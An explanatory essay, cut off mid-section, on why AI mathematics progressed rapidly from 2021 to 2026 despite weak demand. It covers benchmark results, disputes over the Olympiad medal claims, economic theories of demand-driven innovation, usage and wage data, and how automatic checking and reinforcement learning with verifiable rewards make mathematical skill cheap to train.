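# Why AI mathematics advanced quickly despite weak commercial demand

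## How far did AI mathematics advance, and why is the speed a puzzle?

AI mathematics is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models, to solve mathematical problems and write proofs. In 2023 the leading models still struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and by the summer of 2026 AI systems were settling questions that had been open for decades. AI improved about as fast at mathematics as at programming over these years, even though few customers paid for mathematics and many paid for help with programming. This is hard to explain if AI skills improve in proportion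 to what customers pay for them.

The puzzle is why laboratories chose to work on mathematics at all, and why they succeeded so quickly once they did. These questions may have different answers. Investment alone may not explain the speed, since many research problems have received money and effort for decades with little result.

### Three kinds of mathematical task

"Mathematics" covers tasks that differ a good deal in how anyone can tell whether the work is right.

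The answer to a final-answer problem is a single number or expression. An example is counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400, and a program can mark a response by comparing its final answer with 400. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model gets full marks even if it guesses 400 or reaches it through two errors that cancel.

A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical language. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, we can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Comparing a proof with a stored answer would not show whether it is correct, because the problem already states the conclusion and another correct proof could be worded very differently. A person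 or another model has to read the argument and judge it. Olympiad problems, which are hard competition problems for school students, need no advanced theory but do require written proofs like this one, usually pages long.

A formal proof is a proof in a programming language, written so that a computer can check every step. Most recent work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The same fact about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

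```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℕ) : ∃ k, (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*k := by
  use a + b + 1
  ring
```

The first line states the claim that for any natural numbers a and b, there exists a k such that the two odd numbers add up to twice k. The second line sets k to a + b + 1. This leaves an algebraic equation, which Lean checks in the third line using the ordinary rules of algebra. If the second line used a + b instead, the third would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

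Lean's acceptance shows that the statement in the file follows from the rules. A person still has to confirm that it is the statement the mathematician had in mind, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, but this is a much smaller job than reading a long proof. The drawback for AI developers was that people have written very little formal mathematics compared with ordinary mathematical prose, so models had few examples to learn from.

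### The scores up to 2025

Three tests supplied most of the final-answer results. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest of fifteen questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its questions are new every year, which lowers the odds that they were in a model's training data.

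Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) assembled *miniF2F*, a formal-proof benchmark of 488 statements from school competitions, including the Olympiad, and from school and undergraduate courses. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2024) built the harder *PutnamBench*, which launched with 640 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates.

The developers reported the later scores in the table themselves. OpenAI published its scores in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) and *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its results in the *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* paper (2024), and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published its results in the *Seed-Prover* paper (2025).

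| Date | Test | System | Score | Who or what graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GSM8K | GPT-3 with a second model choosing among its answers | about 55% | Program |
| March 2023 | GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92% | Program |
| 2021 | MATH | Best model at launch | 6.9% | Program |
| September 2024 | MATH (500-problem sample) | OpenAI o1 | 94.8% | Program |
| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 12% | Program |
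| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 74% | Program |
| August 2025 | AIME 2025 | GPT-5 | 94.6% | Program |
| July 2024 | Olympiad 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Two mathematicians, by Olympiad rules |
| July 2025 | Olympiad 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points | Olympiad coordinators |
| July 2025 | Olympiad 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35 of 42 points | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
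| 2021 | miniF2F (Lean) | Best model at launch, eight attempts | 29.2% | Lean |
| August 2024 | miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | Lean |
| July 2025 | miniF2F | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Lean |
| July 2024 | PutnamBench | Systems tested at launch | a handful of problems | Proof checkers |
| July 2025 | PutnamBench | Seed-Prover | just over 50% | Lean |

Results clearly improved, although percentages on different tests are not directly comparable and some of these systems made many attempts per problem while others made one. GSM8K and MATH became saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and miniF2F followed in 2025.

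The comparison with programming is less exact. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the AIME score rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1, while the models' standing in competitive programming rose from the 11th percentile of human contestants to the 89th. Contest programming is related to the work that companies buy but isn't the same, so these results support only the rough conclusion that mathematics advanced about as fast as programming.

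In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who led its 2025 Olympiad effort, compared the tests by how long a top human needs per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 for MATH, 10 for AIME and 100 for the Olympiad. He also recalled that in 2021, when his doctoral adviser had him forecast progress up to July 2025, he predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Prediction markets also rated an Olympiad gold in 2025 as unlikely. So people following the field, including some who worked on the problem, did not expect this speed.

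### What the Olympiad results consisted of

The Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants work on three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2024 Google DeepMind combined two specialised systems to attempt that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's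 problem selection committee, marked the solutions.

People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it great work at the time, but noted that each problem took a large amount of computing and that people had helped with the formalization.

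A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems, working from the official problem statements and writing its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five, also in ordinary language, and Wei said it had used neither tools nor the internet. Among formal systems, the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five problems and ByteDance's system solved four, but people again had to rewrite the questions for them and the work took days.

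### Objections to the comparison with students

None of these systems competed in the Olympiad as a contestant, and mathematicians raised several objections to calling the results medals.

In 2025 the Olympiad's organisers had their own coordinators grade some companies' solutions for the first time. Google took part, but OpenAI relied instead on three former medallists, who all had to agree on each score. In a June 2025 exchange on the Lean community's forum (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Myers had already argued that a proper comparison with human scores required the same mark schemes, which the Olympiad does not publish. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the organisers had invited the company to a Lean version of the event, which it declined because it was working in natural language, and that nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

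I would put little weight on the marking of OpenAI's proofs if they were secret, but OpenAI has published them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a review by a research group that measures AI capabilities, found no logical gaps in OpenAI's five solutions or Google's five. Reading a proof doesn't show how it was produced, though. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said in a statement quoted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) that the organisers could not validate the methods, the amount of computing, the extent of human involvement or whether the results could be reproduced. That reservation applies to Google as much as to OpenAI, and Google noted in its own announcement that the official review did not cover its system.

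Tao's main example in 2025 was computing time. He imagined a team leader who puts the students into an expensive time-acceleration machine, so that they have months to work during a four-and-a-half-hour exam. A model that runs many lines of reasoning in parallel is in a similar position. In Tao's other examples of changed formats, the leader rewrites the questions, hints at promising approaches, or quietly withdraws a team that has done badly. He wrote that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these formats.

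Google disclosed that some of this applied to its model, which explored several solutions at once, had access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and received general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. OpenAI said that its model had kept to the students' time limits and that its methods were general-purpose, but it did not say how much computing power the model used.

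In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised the related worry that models often generate many solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the best script. Each company submitted one solution per problem, but that doesn't show how many drafts its system discarded first. Wei said OpenAI's model recognised that it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, which is some evidence that the system could sort its own work without a person's help.

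*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies to Tao's objections that almost any high-school student would still score close to zero with extra time, teammates and hints. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objections, which are strongest against ranking one model above another, or above a student with the same score. They do less to weaken the claim of progress between 2024 and 2025, because the conditions became harder, going from days to hours and from translated problems to the original text.

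The difficulty of the problems, on the other hand, does cut into that claim. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale on which 5 is easy and 50 is what he calls brutal. Epoch AI used his ratings to show how lopsided the 2025 paper was:

| 2025 problem | Field | Chen's rating | Gold-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
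| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in difficulty the year before. The 2025 models had no comparable problem to attempt, since the ones they solved were all much easier and the one they missed was much harder. Deep Think had also solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad by May 2025. The models' solutions to Problem 1 were also unremarkable. They needed paragraphs of algebra to show that removing one side of a triangular array leaves a smaller array of the same kind, which a human can see at a glance.

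It is harder to say how far ahead of public models the gold-scoring systems were. Riehl wrote that none of the commercial models tested by MathArena, a project that runs new competition problems through released models, produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI, looking at the best of four runs, credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving Problem 3 and coming fairly close on two others. It concluded that the medals showed a gain in reliability, since the gold-scoring models produced five complete proofs with one submission each, but gave little sign of a new kind of ability. If that is right, the jump from 28 to 35 points overstates what changed in those twelve months, and much of the progress came earlier and more gradually.

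### The record since then

The Olympiad stopped being a useful measure in 2026. At that July's contest in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each said that its system had scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 students did the same, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The rules addressed some of the objections raised in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, worked under a time limit, and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said that the rules also barred people from choosing among several of the system's solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). The companies did not publish enough to compare computing or the number of attempts, so Tao's time-machine objection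 still applies. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to four other AI models and reported full marks for all of them in his own unofficial test.

In 2025 the standard caution was that solving contest problems is not research. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Willison (2025), said that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal, he could not help any research mathematician there.

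The distinction still holds for people, but AI closed the gap quickly. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry question open since 1946. A week later human researchers adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and OpenAI followed with ten solutions to open problems from an internal version of Astra. At that point AI had solved no problems in the two hardest categories of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's collection of major unsolved questions. The six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, worth a million dollars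 each, seemed as far beyond AI as beyond people. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a proof checked in Lean.

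## How weak was the demand, and what would a demand-driven explanation predict?

The Olympiad proofs of 2025 and the counterexamples of 2026 had no obvious buyer. This counts against the view that commercial demand drives AI progress, but how strongly depends on what counts as demand. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s, when their examples were patents on industrial equipment, and much of the argument applies to AI.

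### Demand in the economics of innovation

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist, made the best-known case for demand in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He held that people invent largely for gain, so inventive effort follows the size of the market. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, identified two premises behind this view. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible enough to follow profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because a good invention earns more there and partly because more people encounter the market's problems, including some with a talent for solving them.

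Schmookler tested the idea on US patents for capital goods, the equipment firms use in production. He took up to 23 industries, including oil refining, glass, sugar and railways, and compared each one's spending on new equipment with the number of patents for that kind of equipment. In several periods between 1936 and 1950, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents between industries. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents.

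The result was weaker when Schmookler sorted patents by the industry that made the invention instead of the industry that used it, with sales accounting for only about 43% of the variation. He thought this was because some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, have more scientific knowledge to draw on and so produce more inventions per dollar of sales. Their inventions then go to whichever industries want them. For example, an electronics company might invent a control system that only oil refineries use, and the refineries' demand would explain the invention better than the electronics market would.

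Scherer repeated the exercise with about 15,000 patents that 443 large US companies received in 1976 and 1977. Four students with different technical backgrounds read every patent and recorded which industry made each invention and which would use it. Across 245 industries, investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in equipment patents. For patents on industrial materials, the best measures of demand accounted for less than 20%. Demand still mattered in every test, but much less than Schmookler had found. Scherer could not tell whether the difference came from errors in his classification or from Schmookler's choice of industries, which leaned towards older ones such as clothing and lumber.

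Other economists doubted that such studies measured demand at all. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a group of studies that had concluded that demand governs innovation. They found that most of the studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included influences that belong elsewhere and no longer resembled market demand as economists define it. They thought that demand and supply were both crucial and objected to studying only one of them. A reader's summary of the paper on AcaWiki adds that demand is more naturally connected with whether an invention sells than with whether anyone makes it.

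Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a good invention creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by looking at the ages of the US population, which no drug company controls. As the baby boomers aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and to 4 to 6% more drugs whose active ingredient was new to the US market.

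Those figures look large because they are measured against the potential market, meaning the market size that population and income alone would imply. In a separate dataset, a 1% rise in potential market size went with about a 4% rise in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the actual market. Later work suggests a weaker effect. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* used deaths from each class of disease and national income to isolate changes in market size, and estimated that a 10% larger market leads to 2.5% more new drugs. It put the usual estimate from earlier studies at about 5%.

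The choice of estimate matters a great deal when two markets differ in size as much as those for programming and mathematics. If innovation is proportional to market size, a market a hundred times the size of another should get a hundred times as many new products. The usual earlier estimate implies ten times as many, and the lowest estimate only about three times as many. These numbers are only a rough guide, because nobody measured the effects over such a range and drugs aren't language models. But they suggest that "AI improves in proportion to what customers pay" is a stronger claim than much of the evidence on drugs would support.

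The theory leaves room for cost as well. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, had already described invention as a response to profit opportunities in which the state of scientific knowledge affects the cost, and hence the profit. Acemoglu and Linn's model has both sides too. With their notation simplified, it comes to this:

**new drugs per year = a × p × M − r**

Here M is annual sales in the market, a is the profit margin on those sales, p is the rate of innovation that a dollar of research buys, and r is the interest rate. If the result is negative, no company does any research. Because the formula multiplies p by M, a market half the size gets as many new drugs in the model, for half the spending, if research in it is twice as productive. Acemoglu and Linn allowed that large differences in productivity could matter more than market size, and said that only evidence could settle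 the question.

### Current sales, derived demand and expected demand

The claim that AI improves where the money is has at least three versions, and weak sales of mathematics can refute only the simplest.

In the purely demand-driven explanation, laboratories improve a skill in proportion to what customers pay for it now. If mathematics brought in a hundredth of the revenue of programming, it should have improved about a hundredth as fast. The two skills advanced at roughly the same rate, so this explanation fails if current sales of mathematics were much smaller than sales of programming. Usage and wage figures can help establish whether they were.

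Derived demand is harder to rule out, because it could exist even if few customers ask for proofs. Someone who buys a car also pays for the steel in it. Customers might likewise pay for mathematics when they buy programming help, engineering calculations or financial analysis that is better because the model is good at mathematics. Schmookler's patent research offers a precedent, since the demand that best explained an invention often came from outside the industry that made it.

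Evidence that training on mathematics does little for the products customers buy would count against derived demand as an explanation. Even if such training helps, a laboratory that wants a better programming assistant can train it on programming. An explanation based on derived demand therefore has to show why mathematics was worth adding, perhaps because mathematical problems are cheaper to use in training or because they teach something that programming tasks do not.

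The third version is about expected demand, meaning sales that investors hope for later. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that drug research responds to changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead, and Scherer suspected that corporate inventors anticipate good conditions before they fully arrive. Investors in mathematics start-ups are presumably betting on future demand too. Weak current sales are not evidence against this explanation, because such bets usually start with weak sales.

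Drug companies could base their forecasts on population data, though. In 1980, they could use a census to estimate roughly how many Americans would be in their fifties in 2005. No comparable data exist for future buyers of mathematical proofs. To test whether expected demand explains the progress in AI, we would need to know which customers a laboratory or investor predicted at the time would buy, roughly how much, and by when. Without a date, a lack of sales could not disprove the prediction, because the sales could still be a few years away.

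If demand is defined too broadly, no possible result could contradict the demand explanation. Schmookler himself came close to such a definition in a 1962 article, where he wrote that new goods and techniques are unlikely to appear without some existing demand, though it might be "possibly only latent". A defender of the explanation could go further and count researchers' desire for prestige and a marketing department's desire for publicity as demand. The defender could then say that laboratories worked on mathematics because demand was high enough, but would have blamed low demand if they had ignored it. On this definition, saying that laboratories worked on mathematics because there was demand means only that they had some reason to, which nobody disputes.

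Mowery and Rosenberg criticized earlier studies for using "demand" too broadly. To avoid the same mistake, the term should cover only payments by customers, whether direct, derived or expected. Prestige and publicity may also have motivated the laboratories, but they are separate reasons and need separate evidence.

### A simple model of the laboratory's choice

The reasons can be put side by side in a simple model. A laboratory works on a skill when the benefits together exceed the cost:

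**current sales + later sales + spillover + prestige + publicity > cost**

Each benefit is an amount of money. Current sales are the profit on what customers pay for the skill itself. Later sales count at their expected value, so a 10% chance of earning $80 million is worth $8 million. Spillover, which includes much of derived demand, is the extra profit from other products that training on this skill improves. An example from drug research is Viagra, which came out of work on high blood pressure and angina. Prestige is worth what the laboratory would otherwise have to spend to attract the same researchers, and publicity is worth what it would otherwise spend to reach the same customers and investors.

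How far the skill improves is a separate calculation:

**progress = spending ÷ cost of one unit of improvement**

The following numbers are invented, and all but the last row are in millions of dollars.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Current sales | 2 | 300 |
| Later sales | 8 | 100 |
| Spillover | 15 | 20 |
| Prestige | 10 | 5 |
| Publicity | 5 | 5 |
| **Total benefit** | **40** | **430** |
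| Spending | 30 | 300 |
| Cost of one unit of improvement | 1 | 10 |
| **Units of improvement** | **30** | **30** |

Programming has 150 times the current sales of mathematics and receives ten times the spending. Both skills still improve by 30 units, because each unit of improvement costs a tenth as much in mathematics. A skill can therefore improve quickly even if its market is small.

With both advantages, the laboratory spends $30 million on mathematics and gets 30 units. If current sales were the only benefit, it would spend at most $2 million and get 2 units. If it spent the full $30 million but mathematics were as expensive to improve as programming, it would get 3 units. With neither advantage, $2 million at $10 million a unit would buy a fifth of a unit. Thirty units is 150 times as much, with a factor of 15 from the extra spending and a factor of 10 from the lower cost. Motives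 such as spillover and prestige account for the extra spending and so help explain why laboratories worked on mathematics, but they cannot explain why each dollar bought so much improvement.

Cost also affects whether a laboratory starts at all. Suppose a system needs 30 units of improvement before it can win an Olympiad medal, and that no one benefits from anything less. At $1 million a unit, the medal costs $30 million, which is less than the total benefit of $40 million. At $10 million a unit, it costs $300 million, and the laboratory would spend the money on something else. So a fall in the cost of improvement can lead a laboratory to enter a field even when demand hasn't changed.

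A company that is already training a large model for programming and general conversation has paid for the computers, the staff and most of the training, so it pays only the additional cost of including mathematical problems. A small benefit can therefore justify work on mathematics more easily at a large laboratory than at a company that would have to build a model from scratch.

The model's obvious weakness is that nobody has a unit of improvement that applies to both mathematics and programming. A higher score on a mathematics contest, for example, has no exact equivalent in software. The model also assumes that each unit costs the same, which is unrealistic because later improvements may cost far more than early ones. It helps keep track of which fact supports which claim, but it can't show how much of the real progress came from money and how much from low cost.

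### How much people used AI for mathematics

Direct evidence of demand for AI is better on use than on sales. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation into one of 24 categories, and no person read the messages. Mathematical calculation made up 3% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, data analysis 0.4%, and tutoring or teaching 10.2%.

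At face value, these figures count against the premise that programming had a large market and mathematics had hardly any. ChatGPT's users sent about seven messages about mathematical calculation for every ten about programming. A 3% share is also a large number of messages. Users of the consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 2% would have been more than 50 million a day.

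But the sample leaves out much of the demand for programming. It covers only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), not companies on the Business and Enterprise plans. It also excludes tools that send requests to OpenAI's models through its API, and many programmers had moved to such tools. The share of ChatGPT messages asking for technical help (programming, calculation and data analysis) fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggested that programming had grown rapidly elsewhere, in code editors and in agents that write software on their own. They reported that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, were about computer programming, while the share in ChatGPT was 4.2%.

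The category is also a poor measure of demand for advanced mathematics. "Mathematical calculation" probably covers percentages, equations and perhaps integrals. None of the 24 categories is for proofs, so we can't tell from the study how many people wanted one, though a large group would probably have been noticed.

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by the occupation that would normally do the task. In the June 2026 edition, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of Claude's use, against 4% of US employment (Anthropic, 2026). This share overstates demand for mathematics because the category, taken from the official US classification of jobs, groups mathematicians with programmers, and most of the activity is software work. For an earlier edition in which the category had a 37% share, Chatterji and colleagues noted that programming and other IT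 tasks accounted for at least 30 percentage points. That left at most about seven points for everything else, including statistics and data analysis as well as mathematics.

Figures for single countries give the same impression. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that 45.2% of Claude tasks in India belonged to software-related occupations, and that modifying existing software was the most common task. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports that computing occupations accounted for 25.9% of use in Uruguay, while "mathematics and theory of computation" accounted for 2.1% of conversations. The 2.1% figure covers one small country and includes some computer science, but it is one of the few published counts of mathematics as a subject.

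### From messages to money

Mathematics probably accounted for a smaller share of revenue than of messages. API customers pay by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word. In Anthropic's June data on work-related conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as many as the median. One app can therefore use as many tokens as fifteen explanations. It seems likely that most mathematical questions resemble requests for an explanation, though Anthropic didn't measure this. If they do, they would bring in far less revenue than the same number of programming sessions.

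People also choose different models for the two kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of the index that users chose Opus, then its most capable and most expensive class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. Coding remained the most common use even on Claude's consumer website, although much of it was moving to the API.

Subscription revenue does not show how much customers pay for mathematics, because they pay the same monthly price whether they ask about integrals or recipes. A better measure of demand is the revenue a company would lose if its model were worse at mathematics and equally good at everything else. The company might lose a good deal if the model made errors in simple arithmetic, since accountants, engineers and shopkeepers would stop trusting it, but very few subscribers would notice if it could no longer solve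 hard Olympiad problems. A company can therefore have real demand for reliable calculation and almost none for difficult proofs, though no public data measure the lost revenue directly.

Wages allow a comparison that doesn't depend on who happens to use a chatbot. Multiplying the number of people in an occupation by their median pay gives a rough idea of what employers already spend on that kind of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted between 2,000 and 3,000 mathematicians in the mid-2020s and about 1.7 million software developers. Median pay was roughly $120,000 a year for the mathematicians and $130,000 for the developers. Taking 2,500 as the number of mathematicians, the calculation is:

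| | Number employed | Median pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,500 | $120,000 | $0.3 billion |
| Software developers | 1,700,000 | $130,000 | $221 billion |

Employers therefore spent more than 700 times as much on software developers. The inputs are rounded, but a 20% error in any of them would still leave a factor of several hundred.

The definition of a mathematician matters more. The official count leaves out most people who do mathematics for a living, since it lists university mathematicians as teachers and counts statisticians and actuaries separately. Even if the true number of people paid mainly for mathematical reasoning were fifty times higher, at 125,000, their total pay at the same median would be $15 billion, about a fifteenth of the total for developers. Many engineers and programmers also use some mathematics every day, but employers pay them for bridges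 and software, so the demand for their mathematics derives from the demand for those products.

The wage comparison also bears on expected demand because it measures a potential market, somewhat as Acemoglu and Linn did with population and income. The potential market for replacing today's mathematicians is tiny, so an investor who expects large sales from mathematical AI must be counting on new uses, such as proving that software has no security flaws, or on mathematics as part of a product that sells for other reasons.

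### The student market

Students are the best evidence that some people were paying for AI mathematics. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, more than twice the share for programming, and the sample understates student use because it excludes the Education plan and users who gave an age under 18. On Claude, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. By May 2026 it was back to about 16%, according to THD's *La Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l'utilisation de Claude*, and in Tunisia it was more than half. Anthropic also found that mathematical queries were characteristic of coursework.

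These figures don't show how much of the tutoring was in mathematics. If a quarter was, which is only a guess, mathematical tutoring would have made up about 2.5% of ChatGPT messages. Adding the 3% for calculation would put mathematics ahead of programming within the consumer product. On this evidence, demand for mathematics was not negligible. Many of these students paid nothing, but some might subscribe later, and a company competing for students would want a model that gets their homework right.

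Homework, however, doesn't require a model that can win an Olympiad medal. By September 2024 the best models already scored close to full marks on GSM8K and MATH. Some students still wanted clearer explanations, fewer mistakes and help with university courses that require proofs. But most proofs in those courses are standard and appear in many textbooks, and very few students need a formal proof in Lean.

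The purely demand-driven explanation therefore accounts reasonably well for progress in school mathematics, but poorly for what came next. If mathematics is a single skill, a company that makes its model more reliable at homework will also make it better at Olympiad problems. That might explain some of the progress on final-answer problems, where school exercises and contest questions differ mainly in difficulty, but it doesn't explain why laboratories built separate systems for proof. AlphaProof needed problems translated by hand and days of computing, so it was of no practical use to students doing homework.

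## How did automatic checking make mathematical skill cheap to train?

Training a model by trial and error requires telling good attempts from bad ones, often millions of times. For business letters or legal advice, a laboratory has to pay people to judge the attempts or rely on another model to do it. For much of mathematics, a short program can judge them. This is the main reason to think that each dollar bought more improvement in mathematics than it would have elsewhere.

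### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei (not Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad effort) generalized this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He began with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which may take half an hour to solve but which anyone can check in a minute. He then proposed a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

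Wei listed five conditions that make a task verifiable. Mathematics meets most of them:

| Condition | Final-answer problem | Formal proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, it matches the stored answer | Yes, it follows Lean's rules |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Usually, though some proof steps run long enough to need a time limit |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes |
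| The check tracks real quality closely | Partly, because bad reasoning can reach the right answer | Yes for the proof, but not for whether the statement is the intended one |
| Solutions to one problem can be ranked | No, only right or wrong | Only in minor ways, such as by length |

Wei suggested getting around the last condition by averaging many right-or-wrong results. A developer learns little from one attempt, but a model that succeeds in seven attempts out of ten is clearly better than one that succeeds in three.

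Wei's explanation for the law is that a neural network learns through a great many small adjustments, each of which needs a signal about what worked. A program that compares two numbers can supply millions of these signals in a day. Wei's example of the opposite extreme is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but would take years to test.

The evidence he gave for the law is weaker than his explanation of it. He pointed out that AI had solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones met the first four conditions. But he also said that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions was unlikely to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks exclude most tasks that are hard to check, and AI's results on these benchmarks can't show that it does worse on those tasks.

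Easy checking is also not enough by itself. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, so it can easily check a proposed factorization of their product, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Wei's law allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but that makes it hard to refute, because a defender could blame any failure on the task being impossible. A safer reading is that, of two tasks a model can sometimes do, the one that costs less to check will usually cost less to train.

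Software tests check code automatically, so the law also applies to programming. The law alone doesn't explain why mathematics would be cheaper to improve than programming.

### How a model learns from stored answers

Laboratories call the basic method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts, describing how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned only to predict text, and trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any human-written worked solutions.

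For a mathematics problem, the training went like this:

1. The model attempted the problem 16 times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differed.
2. In each attempt the model wrote out its reasoning and then put a final answer in a set place, such as a box.
3. A program compared that answer with the stored one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The model also earned a reward for keeping to the required layout.
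4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compared the 16 rewards and adjusted the model, so that the better attempts became more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024, gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

If two of eight attempts in a group are correct, and we ignore the reward for layout, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the two correct attempts and more gently away from the six wrong ones.

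The older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computing the second model would need.

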